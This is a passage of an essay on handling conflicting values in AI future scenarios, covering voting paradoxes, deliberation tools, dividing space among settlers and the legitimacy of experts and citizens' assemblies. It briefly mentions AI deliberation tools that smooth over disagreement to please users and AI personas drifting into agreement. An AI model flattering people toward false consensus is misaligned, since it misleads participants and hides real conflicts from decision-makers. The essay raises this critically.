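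Voting doesn't settle it either. Groups 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, groups 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and groups 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each group's own preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. In a knockout vote, the order of the votes would decide the winner. If X meets Y first, X wins that vote and then loses to Z. If Y meets Z first, X is the final winner, and if Z meets X first, Y is.

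In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer voting rule can fully escape this kind of trouble. He considered rules that turn each person's ranking of three or more options into a ranking for the whole group, and set four conditions:

- The rule must work whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too.
- The group's choice between A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.
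- No single person may always get their way.

No rule meets all four conditions. Groups can still make decisions, but any rule they use must break one of the conditions at least some of the time.

In this example, rankings give an organiser little information. Each future comes first for one group, second for another and last for the third, so a rule that uses only rankings and treats all groups and all futures alike can only produce a tie.

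Scores break the tie because they also record how strongly people feel, and Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use this information. But adding scores only makes sense if an 8 from one group means the same as an 8 from another. Suppose Group 2 had stretched its scores so that its favourite got 10, giving X 0, Y 10 and Z 6.25. Z would then win with 16.25, against 16 for each of the others, even though Group 2's preferences were the same.

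The organiser can also change the result by choosing how many people to invite from each group, without persuading anyone or miscounting a vote. If Group 2 is twice as large, so that its scores count twice, the totals become 16 for X, 22 for Y and 20 for Z, and Y wins. Tripling Group 3 instead makes Z the winner, with 29 against 28 for X.

Whoever sets the weights can also choose the winner, because a weight of two for Group 2 has the same effect as inviting twice as many of its members. Pascual and colleagues describe two ways to get from individual values to social ones. One is to add them up, perhaps with weights that allow for differences in income. The other is to let people form shared values through discussion, for example in talking circles.

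An organiser who doesn't need to pick a winner can keep all nine scores and the reasons for them instead of averaging the scores. Most of the methods below do this, though each has a drawback.

### A separate future for each set of values

The most direct method is to write one future for each set of values, as IPBES did with its triangle. Pascual and colleagues similarly list several pathways to sustainability, including the green economy, degrowth, Earth stewardship and nature protection, and link each to its own values. In an AI exercise, each group would describe the future it prefers. Group 2 could then explain what people get from a job besides money, which can't be expressed in a score of 8.

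The method leaves somebody else to choose between the futures, since a finance ministry can't pursue both growth and degrowth in the same budget. The organisers also have to decide how many sets of values there are. Participants who want fast growth but also love their jobs, as plenty of people do, might not find a future that suits them.

### A shared minimum

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls proposed that a free society whose citizens hold incompatible religions and philosophies could be stable through an overlapping consensus. People support the same basic political principles, each for reasons from their own outlook. A devout person might support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because people should run their own lives. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which lasts only until one side thinks it can win.

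In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on a particular result without trying to agree on the theory behind it. A well-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that no one asked them why.

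Scenario writers can use this by setting a minimum that every future must meet and leaving the choice above it open. In the example, the organiser might rule out any future that some group scores below 3, which leaves only Z. But a minimum of 2 leaves both Y and Z, and a minimum of 4 leaves nothing, so the result depends heavily on a number that someone has to choose. A minimum also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If it were 2, Group 1 could remove Z by lowering its score from 3 to 1, leaving only Y.

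A written minimum avoids fake scores, but people can agree on the words and mean different things by them. Nearly everyone would sign a ban on torture, but many of them would disagree about whether years of solitary confinement count as torture.

### Several criteria and no total

In multi-criteria analysis, the organiser scores each option on several criteria and can leave the results as a grid. If every group prefers one option to another, the organiser can drop the less preferred one without deciding whose opinion matters more. For example, if the three groups give a fourth future, W, scores of 2, 4 and 6, they all prefer Z to W, so W can be dropped. X, Y and Z all stay, because each is some group's favourite.

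Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer used a version of this in Britain in the late 1990s to compare ways of growing oilseed rape, including genetically modified crops. They interviewed a dozen people from different sides of the argument. Each person chose their own criteria and gave every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score. Readers could then see which options scored well from several points of view, and whether people disagreed about the facts or about what mattered.

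The organiser can still bias a grid by adding rows. Three separate criteria for jobs, wages and unemployment will look three times as important as one for privacy. Readers also tend to add up the rows in their heads, which the Government Office for Science's radar charts encourage.

A result without a total may also be harder to use, though the evidence is indirect. Pascual and colleagues found that fewer than 5 per cent of published studies on the value of nature report that anyone used them in a policy decision. That figure covers more than 50 methods, many of which produce a single number, so a total doesn't guarantee that officials will use the result.

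### Q methodology

All of these methods start from groups that somebody has already defined. Q methodology, which the British psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935, instead finds the groups from how people rank statements.

A researcher collects what people say about a subject and picks a few dozen statements. Each participant then sorts them into a grid that runs from "most disagree" to "most agree", with only a few places at the two ends. Participants in most of the AI workshops could ask for fair healthcare, human connection and democratic control all at once. A grid with one place at the top would make them decide which matters most to them.

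The researcher then calculates how similar each pair of people is. Suppose there are only five statements, with scores from +2 to −2. The correlation between two people is:

correlation = 1 − (sum of the squared differences between their scores ÷ 20)

The 20 is twice the sum of the squares of the five scores. If two people's sorts differ only in the order of the top two statements, the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 0.9. If they sort the statements in opposite orders, the squared differences add up to 40, and the correlation is −1. A statistical technique called factor analysis then finds clusters of people who sorted the statements alike, and the researcher looks at which statements set each cluster apart.

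In 1993 the political scientists John Dryzek and Jeffrey Berejikian used Q methodology to study what Americans think about democracy. They found four outlooks, which they named contented republicanism, deferential conservatism, disaffected populism and private liberalism. These don't closely match the political parties, so an organiser who had started by inviting equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans might well have missed them.

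Q methodology is also less sensitive to who is invited. Inviting twice as many people who think like Group 2 would enlarge that cluster but probably wouldn't add or remove a viewpoint. For the same reason, the results don't show how common each viewpoint is. Some averaging remains, because the researcher describes each cluster by a typical sort that may not match any member's. A viewpoint also can't appear if none of the statements express it.

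### Recorded dissent

However a workshop is run, someone usually has to write up a result that not everyone likes. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists several ways a deliberation can end, including consensus, compromise, acquiescence to difference and continuing disagreement. It also proposes asking whether the participants accept their disagreement as legitimate.

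Courts have the most developed practice for recording disagreement. Judges on the US Supreme Court who disagree with a ruling can publish their reasons alongside it. In 1896 John Marshall Harlan was the only justice to object when the court upheld racial segregation on trains. His dissent had no legal force, but later lawyers could use his arguments, and in 1954 the court ruled against segregation in schools.

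The governments that manage Antarctica decide by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes if nobody blocks it. As van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) explain in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, a government can also stand aside, which lets a proposal pass without endorsing it. The record looks the same whether the government stood aside because it mildly supports the proposal, because blocking isn't worth the trouble, or because it strongly objects but will need the others' cooperation later.

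They work out how much a set of minutes can reveal about how often somebody stood aside. Suppose 100 proposals passed, and the minutes show that somebody stood aside on 10 of them and that every member actively supported another 20. Then somebody stood aside on between 10 and 80 proposals. If the minutes record neither stand-asides nor active support, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

Their model also shows that the member least willing to let a proposal through limits what can pass, however many others agree or object. If nineteen governments would accept a strict rule and one would accept only a weak one, the weak rule passes and is recorded as agreed.

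This may favour existing arrangements. Van Elteren and Kleshnina compared 366 proposals that governments had submitted to Antarctic Treaty meetings since 1991. The meetings immediately adopted 80 per cent of the proposals to revise something that already existed, but only 38 per cent of those for something new. In 2025, they updated the management plan for one emperor penguin colony while still disagreeing about special protection for the species. Revisions are often routine, which probably explains some of the gap. But the meetings deferred new proposals, or agreed to them without adopting a formal measure, more often than they recorded a failure to agree, so a reader of the minutes could easily miss the conflict.

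An AI exercise could keep conflicting values on record with little effort by asking everyone to mark each proposal as "support", "stand aside" or "oppose" and to add a sentence of explanation. Getting honest answers is harder. Van Elteren and Kleshnina cite research finding that European ministers sometimes avoid recording their opposition so that voters at home won't blame them for losing. Letting people dissent anonymously would help, but it would make it harder to tell who needs persuading.

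### AI tools that report disagreement

The best-known AI tool for group discussion, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, looks for common ground. It drafts a group statement and revises it after participants comment. More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the research. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the AI's statements to human-written ones in 56 per cent of cases, and groups disagreed less afterwards. The AI was better than the human writers at presenting the majority's position, but not significantly better or worse at including the minority's.

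Less disagreement is a good result if people have understood one another, but less so if the wording has become vague enough for everybody to sign. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that genuine conflicts of value should stay visible, and that when an AI system changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it did so for a reason or to please them.

KITA AI takes the other approach and treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe it as a tool for policymakers, designed around needs that United Nations officials and others had expressed. It runs in three main steps:

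1. **Choosing the participants.** A language model suggests which kinds of people a policy affects and gives each an ethical outlook, or the user supplies both. The participants are AI personas, not people.
2. **The debate.** Each persona makes a proposal with its reasons. An objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and a persona that doesn't answer an objection concedes it. The program maps the arguments and works out which proposals survive.
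3. **The reports.** Several report writers read the same transcript, each through a different value system, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals or an established school of philosophy.

If the personas still disagree at the end, the user gets each position, the reasons for it and figures on its likely effects. With X, Y and Z, a minister might learn that Group 2's objection to X is about work, not money, so a bigger dividend won't help.

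Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also describe two ways to test KITA AI, but they don't report how well it does on either. The first test gives it a past policy debate, blocks web pages from after the debate ended, and checks whether it reproduces the outcome. Because a language model may have learned the outcome in training, the second test changes the original situation and checks whether the proposals change too.

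They warn against treating the results as a public consultation, because the personas carry the biases of the underlying model. Choosing the personas raises the same problem as choosing whom to invite, and they point out that no later step can recover a missing voice. *EJAI* (2026), which describes a similar tool for disputes about data centres, cites research that AI personas can flatten groups and reflect stereotypes. That tool gives two personas the same evidence, has the second reply to the first, and sets out the exchange in a table for the public to judge. Its developers also test whether the two personas drift into agreement, a sensible precaution with language models.

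These tools are probably most useful for showing what kind of disagreement people have. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) sorts the members of a group by whether they give similar reasons and whether they reach the same conclusion:

| | Same conclusion | Different conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar reasons** | Ordinary agreement | Probably a conflict of values |
| **Different reasons** | Agreement of the kind Sunstein described | People may be arguing about different things |

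The paper is about AI agents, but its idea also applies to people. If two people cite the same facts about jobs and one supports X while the other opposes it, more facts probably won't resolve the disagreement. Someone has to decide how similar two sets of reasons must be to count as the same, and the paper treats that threshold as a matter of policy.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes the aim of political deliberation as meta-consensus, in which people share an understanding of why they disagree but still disagree about what to do. For a scenario exercise, this is a more realistic goal than a future everybody likes.

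### Dividing the universe

None of these methods gives all three groups what they want. If each group could live in its own favourite future, the scores would be 10, 8 and 7, adding up to 25 instead of 16, and the worst score would be 7. That wouldn't work on Earth, because one group's superintelligence would affect everyone else, but the epilogue to *AI 2040: Plan A* describes something like it in space.

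The AI Futures Project kept most of this material out of the main story. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team worried about putting off policymakers in Washington with details such as the type of auction used to allocate galaxies. In the epilogue, everyone receives a share of the resources in space, which one reader estimates at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. People can sell their shares or use them to build the society they want. A few rules apply everywhere, including bans on slavery and torture.

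This is Rawls's shared minimum with enormous room above it. *The Technology of Liberalism* contrasts the utilitarian aim of maximizing total welfare, whatever that takes, with the liberal view that everyone gets a sphere that others can't violate and decides what happens inside it. Dividing space suits the liberal view because nobody has to compare Group 1's 10 with Group 2's 0, but it doesn't suit anyone who thinks some uses of a galaxy are far better than others.

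It also works only if people's values are mainly about their own lives. Group 2 might score X at 0 because its members don't want to live without work, in which case a separate galaxy solves the problem. But if they think nobody should live without work, they would score X at 0 wherever it was.

One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that it was a good idea to give large parts of the universe to the many people who are religious fundamentalists or secular fanatics. Another replied that the rules could include a right to leave, although a rule against brainwashing would be harder to define. This second reader argued that the alternative was an all-out war of ideas, and a bet that whoever won would be better than a fair division. The reader added that people used to fight wars over religion all the time, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better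 than most other deals. Dogmatic settlers would also be unlikely, in this reader's view, to keep the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI and philosophy, asked what would stop people from telling their AI to keep them faithful forever. Believers might compete to prove their loyalty this way, and the practice could spread without anyone planning it. The defender expected this to affect only a small share of space, and suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up.

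The first reader wasn't convinced that live and let live was the best policy, because when American forces left Afghanistan the result was terrible for the country's women. The reader also argued that fundamentalists would lock in their beliefs by default, since their communities already encourage them never to question their faith.

History supports the defender, but Wei Dai's point weakens that support. Dogmas have changed in the past partly because parents couldn't fully control what their children came to believe. An AI that could do so would remove one of the main reasons to expect change. A right to leave would therefore be the most important rule, but it would do little for someone whose upbringing had made leaving unthinkable.

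Even a few common rules need someone to enforce them, and news that settlers in one galaxy had broken them might take millions of years to reach the next. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, develops a suggestion in Plan A's material on space. Every spacecraft leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI powerful enough to stop settlers from seizing other people's resources, causing suffering on a vast scale or endangering everyone else. The AI would otherwise leave settlers alone.

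Forethought admits that this would lock in a set of rules, create a single weak point if the AIs shared a flaw, and require a lot of surveillance. It would probably oppose the idea unless there were strong guarantees that the AIs would enforce only the narrow rules. So a plan that leaves people free to differ would depend on a very powerful authority, and people would have to agree on how to instruct it before anyone left.

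Another dispute is about the right to sell one's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that rich people would buy up other people's galaxies, creating a permanent underclass, even if its members were rich by today's standards. Someone with 1,000 galaxies would have about 1,000 times the usable energy of someone with one, and so could live about 1,000 times as long. The post compares the plan to Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, leaving a few people in control. A reader of the announcement instead expected hardly anyone to sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy such large shares.

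The post proposes allocating most of space later and banning sales, much as many countries ban the sale of organs. A commenter pointed out that people could then clone themselves to collect more shares. The author suggested counting clones as one person, which would add another common rule.

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends a less exotic version of the same outlook. It argues that markets under democratic government are the best way to navigate the far future, and that people who expect small mistakes to cause permanent catastrophe underestimate the institutions that helped liberal societies avoid crises predicted in the past. Democracy at least lets people revise the rules, which an early division of space would make difficult. But it also has to combine conflicting preferences, so it again faces Condorcet's and Arrow's problems.

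### What people would want on reflection

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a different answer, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where those wishes agreed.

Reflection can resolve a conflict. Suppose Group 2 scored X at 0 because it believed people living on a dividend would lose the vote. If it learned that this was false, it might raise its score to 6. X would then have the highest total, the highest minimum score and a majority against each rival, ending the cycle. But if Group 2 thinks life without work is a poor life, learning more facts might not change its score. The groups' wishes would then still conflict, and the AI would have no instructions on the question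 that divided them.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the delegates in the epilogue negotiate over space without first having superintelligent AI work out what an ideal civilisation would look like. One author replied that handing such questions to the AIs is basically the right move, and that the epilogue describes a particular division of space only to make the outcome more concrete. The author also accepted that AI might not become good at philosophy by default, and wished the team had thought and written about this more carefully.

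The defender of live and let live was also drawn to extrapolated volition, but wanted a plan that a fairly smart person could read in one paragraph and see as fair. The defender had no such paragraph for extrapolated volition. People often object that a version of themselves who had thought for 1,000 years might want alien things, and that they haven't agreed to be bound by that person's wishes. The defender suggested asking what the future self would do if it were trying to help the present one, and acting only on wishes that appeared consistently across many simulations. This version is more appealing, but nobody could check the result without trusting the AI that ran the simulations.

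People could also do more of the reflecting themselves. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making any new global arrangements explicitly temporary. The AI Futures Project has suggested a partial version, which would distribute a tenth of the resources at first, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. People who changed their minds in the meantime could still decide what to do with most of the universe.

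## What gives anyone the right to say what a good future is?

Every way of handling conflicting values leaves some choices to whoever runs the exercise, such as which futures to compare and what minimum standard they must all meet. People who make these choices tend to defend their right to do so by saying that they are only publishing an opinion, that they know more than others, or that they speak for the people the future will affect.

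### Scenarios as speech

Nobody needs a mandate to publish a scenario. The AI Futures Project had as much right to publish *AI 2027* as a novelist has to publish a novel, and people who dislike it can write their own scenarios. If writers needed official approval to describe a good future, officials would control which futures people heard about.

But scenarios can influence people with power. In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He meant Daniel Kokotajlo, who had discussed *AI 2027* on Douthat's podcast. Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports that Vance read it.

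Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, Gyges argues that readers took *AI 2027* mainly as a warning about competition with China, and that it failed to make the White House take a pause seriously. Another participant thought it was an excellent result that a vice-president treated a pause as conceivable at all. The story reached the White House, but its writers couldn't control what Vance took from it.

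Scenarios can also affect markets. On Sunday 22 February 2026 a small investment research firm, Citrini Research, published a story set in June 2028, in which AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell about 800 points. Shares in American Express, KKR and Blackstone, all named in the story, fell at least 6 per cent, according to The Edge Singapore. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

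Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, also blames uncertainty about trade policy for the fall. IBM fell 13 per cent, its worst day since 2000, but DIGIT, a technology news site, attributes this to Anthropic's claim that its coding tool could rebuild software written in COBOL, an old programming language used on IBM's mainframes. Still, DIGIT cites a report that traders blamed the story for falls in the shares of software and payments companies.

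People who disagree with a scenario can write their own, but it helps to have an audience already. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days. The firm already had an audience on Wall Street, and an office worker with a different idea of 2028 would have struggled to get a hearing.

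Disclaimers don't help much. Citrini said in its preface that its only aim was to model a neglected possibility. Mike Pearl, who wrote a book of hypothetical scenarios, told his readers not to base decisions on it, but some asked him for advice anyway. In *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, Pearl (2026) is alarmed by *Europe 2031*, a story about Europe losing the AI race, written by eight AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors. Members of the European Parliament have read it, and it has informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats.

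Writers can expect this influence, since it is one reason to write a scenario. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team hoped to reach a wide audience and that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. People who choose the form because it persuades should be especially clear about the values and assumptions in their story. They don't need permission to publish it, but their right to publish doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt the future they describe.

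### What experts know

Kokotajlo and his co-authors know far more than most people about how AI companies work, so it makes sense to listen to them on whether inspectors could find hidden chips. That doesn't mean they know better than others whether a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe is worth taking, or whether a life without work is a good one. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever knows best should be in charge. Even if someone has the right answer, other people can still ask why that person should decide for them.

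A tidy solution would be for politicians or the public to choose the goal and for experts to work out how to reach it. The economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch think this is too simple. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, start from three models of expert advice that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas described:

| Model | Who chooses the goals | Who chooses the means |
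|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | Researchers | Researchers |
| Decisionist | Politicians | Researchers |
| Pragmatic | Researchers, politicians and the public, in discussion | The same people, in discussion |

In the technocratic model, economists might compare costs and benefits and recommend limiting global warming to 1.5°C rather than 2°C, as if no ethical judgement were involved. In the decisionist model, politicians choose 2°C and researchers find the cheapest way to get there. If the cheapest way is to grow huge quantities of crops for fuel, which takes land from food, researchers who recommend it have also decided how much hunger matters compared with warming. The pragmatic model avoids this, but Edenhofer and Kowarsch complain that its supporters often don't explain what researchers can contribute to the discussion.

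Edenhofer and Kowarsch propose that researchers act as mapmakers. Working with the people who have a stake in the issue, the researchers would set out several paths, each with its goals, means and likely consequences, including side effects on other things people care about. They would also show where the paths overlap and conflict. Politicians and the public would then choose. If every way of reaching a goal does serious harm, they should reconsider the goal as well as the means. In the example, they might accept a little more warming to keep food affordable. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say that part of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, already works this way to some extent.

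*AI 2040: Plan A* is closer to the technocratic model, since six people chose both the goal and the means, though they can only recommend them. A map of AI futures would put the plan's deal with China beside a full shutdown, the Foresight Institute's Tool AI and muddling through, and describe how each might affect wages, privacy, the balance of power and the risk of catastrophe. If the deal turned out to need more surveillance than people would tolerate, they could adjust the privacy limits or reconsider whether they wanted superintelligence in 2040 at all.

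The proposal would work less well for AI than for climate, because climate researchers largely agree about the physics, while AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is close. A map might therefore need several versions of each path. Mapmakers can also favour a path by leaving out the alternatives, and the work is slow, as it is for IPBES's assessments. Even so, the proposal is probably the best account of what experts can legitimately do, because it uses their knowledge of consequences without treating their preferences as expertise.

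### Those whom the future affects

If experts shouldn't choose, the obvious alternative is the people who will have to live with the result. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For example, people downstream of a factory should have a say in what it puts in the river, even if they live in another country.

The principle is hard to apply because, as the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007, nobody can know whom a decision affects until they know the options, and the options depend on who is already taking part. He concluded that, taken seriously, the principle gives nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. That seems absurd for decisions about a town bypass, but much less so for decisions about superintelligence, which could affect everyone.

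Some theorists prefer to give a say only to the people a rule binds. Under Plan A, the chip rules would directly bind a few companies and governments, while job losses would affect almost everybody, so this narrower principle would exclude most of the people with something to lose.

The all-affected principle also covers people whom organisers find hard or impossible to reach. AI companies can easily consult their customers, but a voice actor who loses work to AI or a family living next to a data centre may never have used a chatbot. Some of these people avoid AI on purpose, and organisers who recruit through an AI product will miss them.

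Future generations can't take part in scenario exercises. Most of the people who would be affected by the division of galaxies in Plan A's epilogue haven't been born, and the decision would change which people are born. Living people can try to represent them. A 2015 Welsh law created a commissioner for future generations, and organisers in the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its plans as if they were living in 2060. These representatives can safely assume that people in 2060 will want clean water, but not that people who grow up without jobs will miss them.

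Some people think that animals, or perhaps AI systems, have interests that matter for their own sake. If so, the principle applies to them too. A human would have to speak for the animals, much as a guardian speaks for a small child. An AI system could speak for itself, but its developer's training would have shaped what it said, and the developer could run a million copies. The organisers can't settle who counts by asking everyone affected, since they would first need to know who counts. They have to decide for themselves and state their decision.

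### A global assembly

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. The political theorist Hélène Landemore noticed that the statement mentioned society only once, as a beneficiary. She makes a similar complaint about *AI 2027* and *Europe 2031* in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She says the first treats the public as people to protect and the second treats them as an audience to win over, but neither proposes a way to find out what ordinary people want.

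Ideally, she would have people deliberate in person in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. Because there may not be time for this, she proposes three stages. In the first, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI that shows where regions differ. In the second, people would discuss the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. In the third, local and national assemblies, and referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft.

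Landemore admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy. ChatGPT had about a billion monthly users by June 2026, so even if they all answered, roughly seven billion people would be left out. She also cites an *Economist* comparison of 25 leading AI models with people in 88 countries, which found that the models' values are often more extreme than the average person's. The models that summarised the world's opinions might therefore distort them.

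She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions, and later generations corrected the exclusion of women without throwing the constitutions away. This is a fair point about documents that people can amend, but it is less reassuring about AI, because some decisions, such as giving machines the final say over nuclear weapons, might be impossible to reverse. The later stages of her plan help only if governments and companies hold off on such decisions until the assemblies have finished.

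Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, have tried to explain why they might wait. Their *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the AI race to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so they leave only if they don't trust the others to stay.

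For example, suppose two countries each gain 4 if both slow down, a country that races gains 3 whatever the other does, and a country that slows down alone gains 0. If a country thinks the chance that its rival will slow down is *p*, it expects 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing. Slowing down is the better bet only when *p* is above three-quarters, so greater trust between the countries can change which choice is better.

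Landemore and Tang say this trust needs verification and a witness that every side believes. Evaluators who are brought in by AI companies and apply those companies' own safety thresholds won't convince a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

The argument depends on everyone preferring the stag, which here is a safe, shared slowdown. A government that would rather dominate its rival will keep racing even if it trusts the other side completely. It is also hard to see how the public could tell whether a company was training a secret model. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a more limited role for an assembly. It could say what a society values and how much risk it will bear, set limits on emergency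 powers in advance, and review afterwards whether institutions respected them. Specialists would investigate technical incidents, where speed, expertise and secrecy matter. On this view, an assembly could declare a 15 per cent risk unacceptable, but wouldn't judge whether 15 per cent was the right estimate.

Tang's experience in Taiwan is some of the best evidence that public deliberation can affect law. In 2015 the vTaiwan project, in which Tang took part, used software called Polis to group people by how they voted on one another's statements about Uber, similar to the way Q methodology groups people. The groups shared some demands, which the government used in its rules for ride-hailing. In 2024, while Tang was digital minister, the government texted 200,000 random numbers to recruit people for an online assembly on scam advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. About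 450 people took part, and parliament passed a law against such scams the same year.

In both cases people discussed a specific problem, in a country whose government wanted an answer and could enforce it. A global assembly would have no parliament or police force. Landemore compares the constitution it might produce to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court can enforce it. She concedes that governments violate the declaration every day.

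The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring the public into international AI governance, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to feed into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. This is a less ambitious goal than a constitution. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign held events in Geneva in July 2026, published recommendations for the next UN dialogue, and spent September working with the public on a toolkit for running assemblies.

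Its interim secretariat, Connected by Data, has considered several designs. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes one in which partners hold local discussions to a common plan and combine the findings in a global report. Another would fund existing assemblies to take up AI questions, so that a standing assembly on climate change, say, would consider AI's effects on the environment. These designs don't need a new world body, but governments would be free to ignore the results.

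### The case against democratising AI

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, thinks exercises like these miss what democracy is. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, published in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, criticises a plan by OpenAI to fund experiments in public deliberation. He argues that a representative group would politely discuss questions that AI companies find a nuisance but avoid those that affect profits, such as who decides when to release a new model, and that the results would bind nobody. Landemore advised OpenAI on the programme, which funded ten teams, and says it never came close to the scale that the company's reach could support.

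Hayley Trowbridge, who studied workshops on the future of local democracy in three European municipalities, uses the term "participation-washing" for processes that ask people about unimportant matters. Trowbridge (2024) warns in *Democratising futures, reinvigorating democracy?* that such processes make people more cynical about government. An assembly that nobody intends to listen to could therefore be worse than not holding one.

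The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich goes further in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) and argues that broad public participation in AI decisions is the wrong aim. He says the call for participation rests on weak grounds because it doesn't answer a demand for legitimation. Governments need public consent because they can force people to obey, but a company that designs a spam filter doesn't have that power. He also thinks more participation would duplicate institutions such as legislatures and regulators, and would use up a lot of people's time and money, which could create new injustices. Finally, he argues that participation can be morally short-sighted and is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that prompt people to ask for it. He would prefer to make the agencies that already govern AI more democratic.

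Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply that eight common arguments for scepticism are misconceptions. They accept that people still disagree about what democratising AI means and whether it is desirable. The best response to Himmelreich may be to distinguish between decisions. He is persuasive about most products, because the public doesn't need to vote on how a chatbot formats a table. But under Plan A, governments would confiscate chips, cap economic growth and eventually give machines the final say over nuclear weapons. Those are uses of state power, so by his own standard they need public consent. Existing legislatures could give some of that consent by ratifying a treaty, though only for their own citizens.

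### Three sources of legitimacy

People who argue about these exercises often mean different things by "legitimate." The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy based on who takes part and legitimacy based on good results, and Vivien Schmidt later added a third kind, based on the quality of the process in between. A scenario exercise can do well on one of these and badly on another.

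Organisers who invite the public often neglect who takes part. *Public participation in futuring* (Barendregt, Bendor and van Eekelen, 2024) reviews 85 papers on projects that involved the public in imagining the future. Organisers sought out specific groups in 54 of the papers and tried for a representative sample in only 10, while 15 papers didn't explain how they had chosen people. Most of the projects took place in rich countries, especially in Europe. The review treats participation as necessary for democratising the future but not sufficient, because participants also need real power in the process.

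That power depends on how the process runs. The Indigenous participants in IPBES's dialogues, for example, commented on a triangle that experts had already drawn. In one of Trowbridge's municipalities, officials showed little interest in recruiting the young people the exercise was meant to include. An expert group with a narrow membership can still run an open process by publishing its reasons and answering critics, as the AI Futures Project mostly did after *Plan A* came out.

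Results are the hardest test to apply to a scenario. If Plan A prevented a catastrophe, people would have a very good reason to be glad of it. But nobody can know in advance whether it will, and people who disagree about what a good future is will also disagree about whether the result was good. So results can confer legitimacy only where nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as survival.

Barendregt and colleagues use Andy Stirling's related distinction between three reasons for inviting people. Organisers may want a better result, they may want more support for a decision, or they may think people have a right to take part. An organiser who only wants a better result can stop inviting people once they have nothing new to add, but a right to take part doesn't depend on adding anything.

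### How much legitimacy a scenario needs

A think-tank essay needs the least justification. Its writers can choose whom to work with, as long as they are open about their values, their funding and the guesses behind their numbers. Acting on the essay requires more justification, mainly from those who act. If the American and Chinese governments adopted Plan A, they would have to justify it to the people it affected, and a recommendation from six well-informed people would not be enough.

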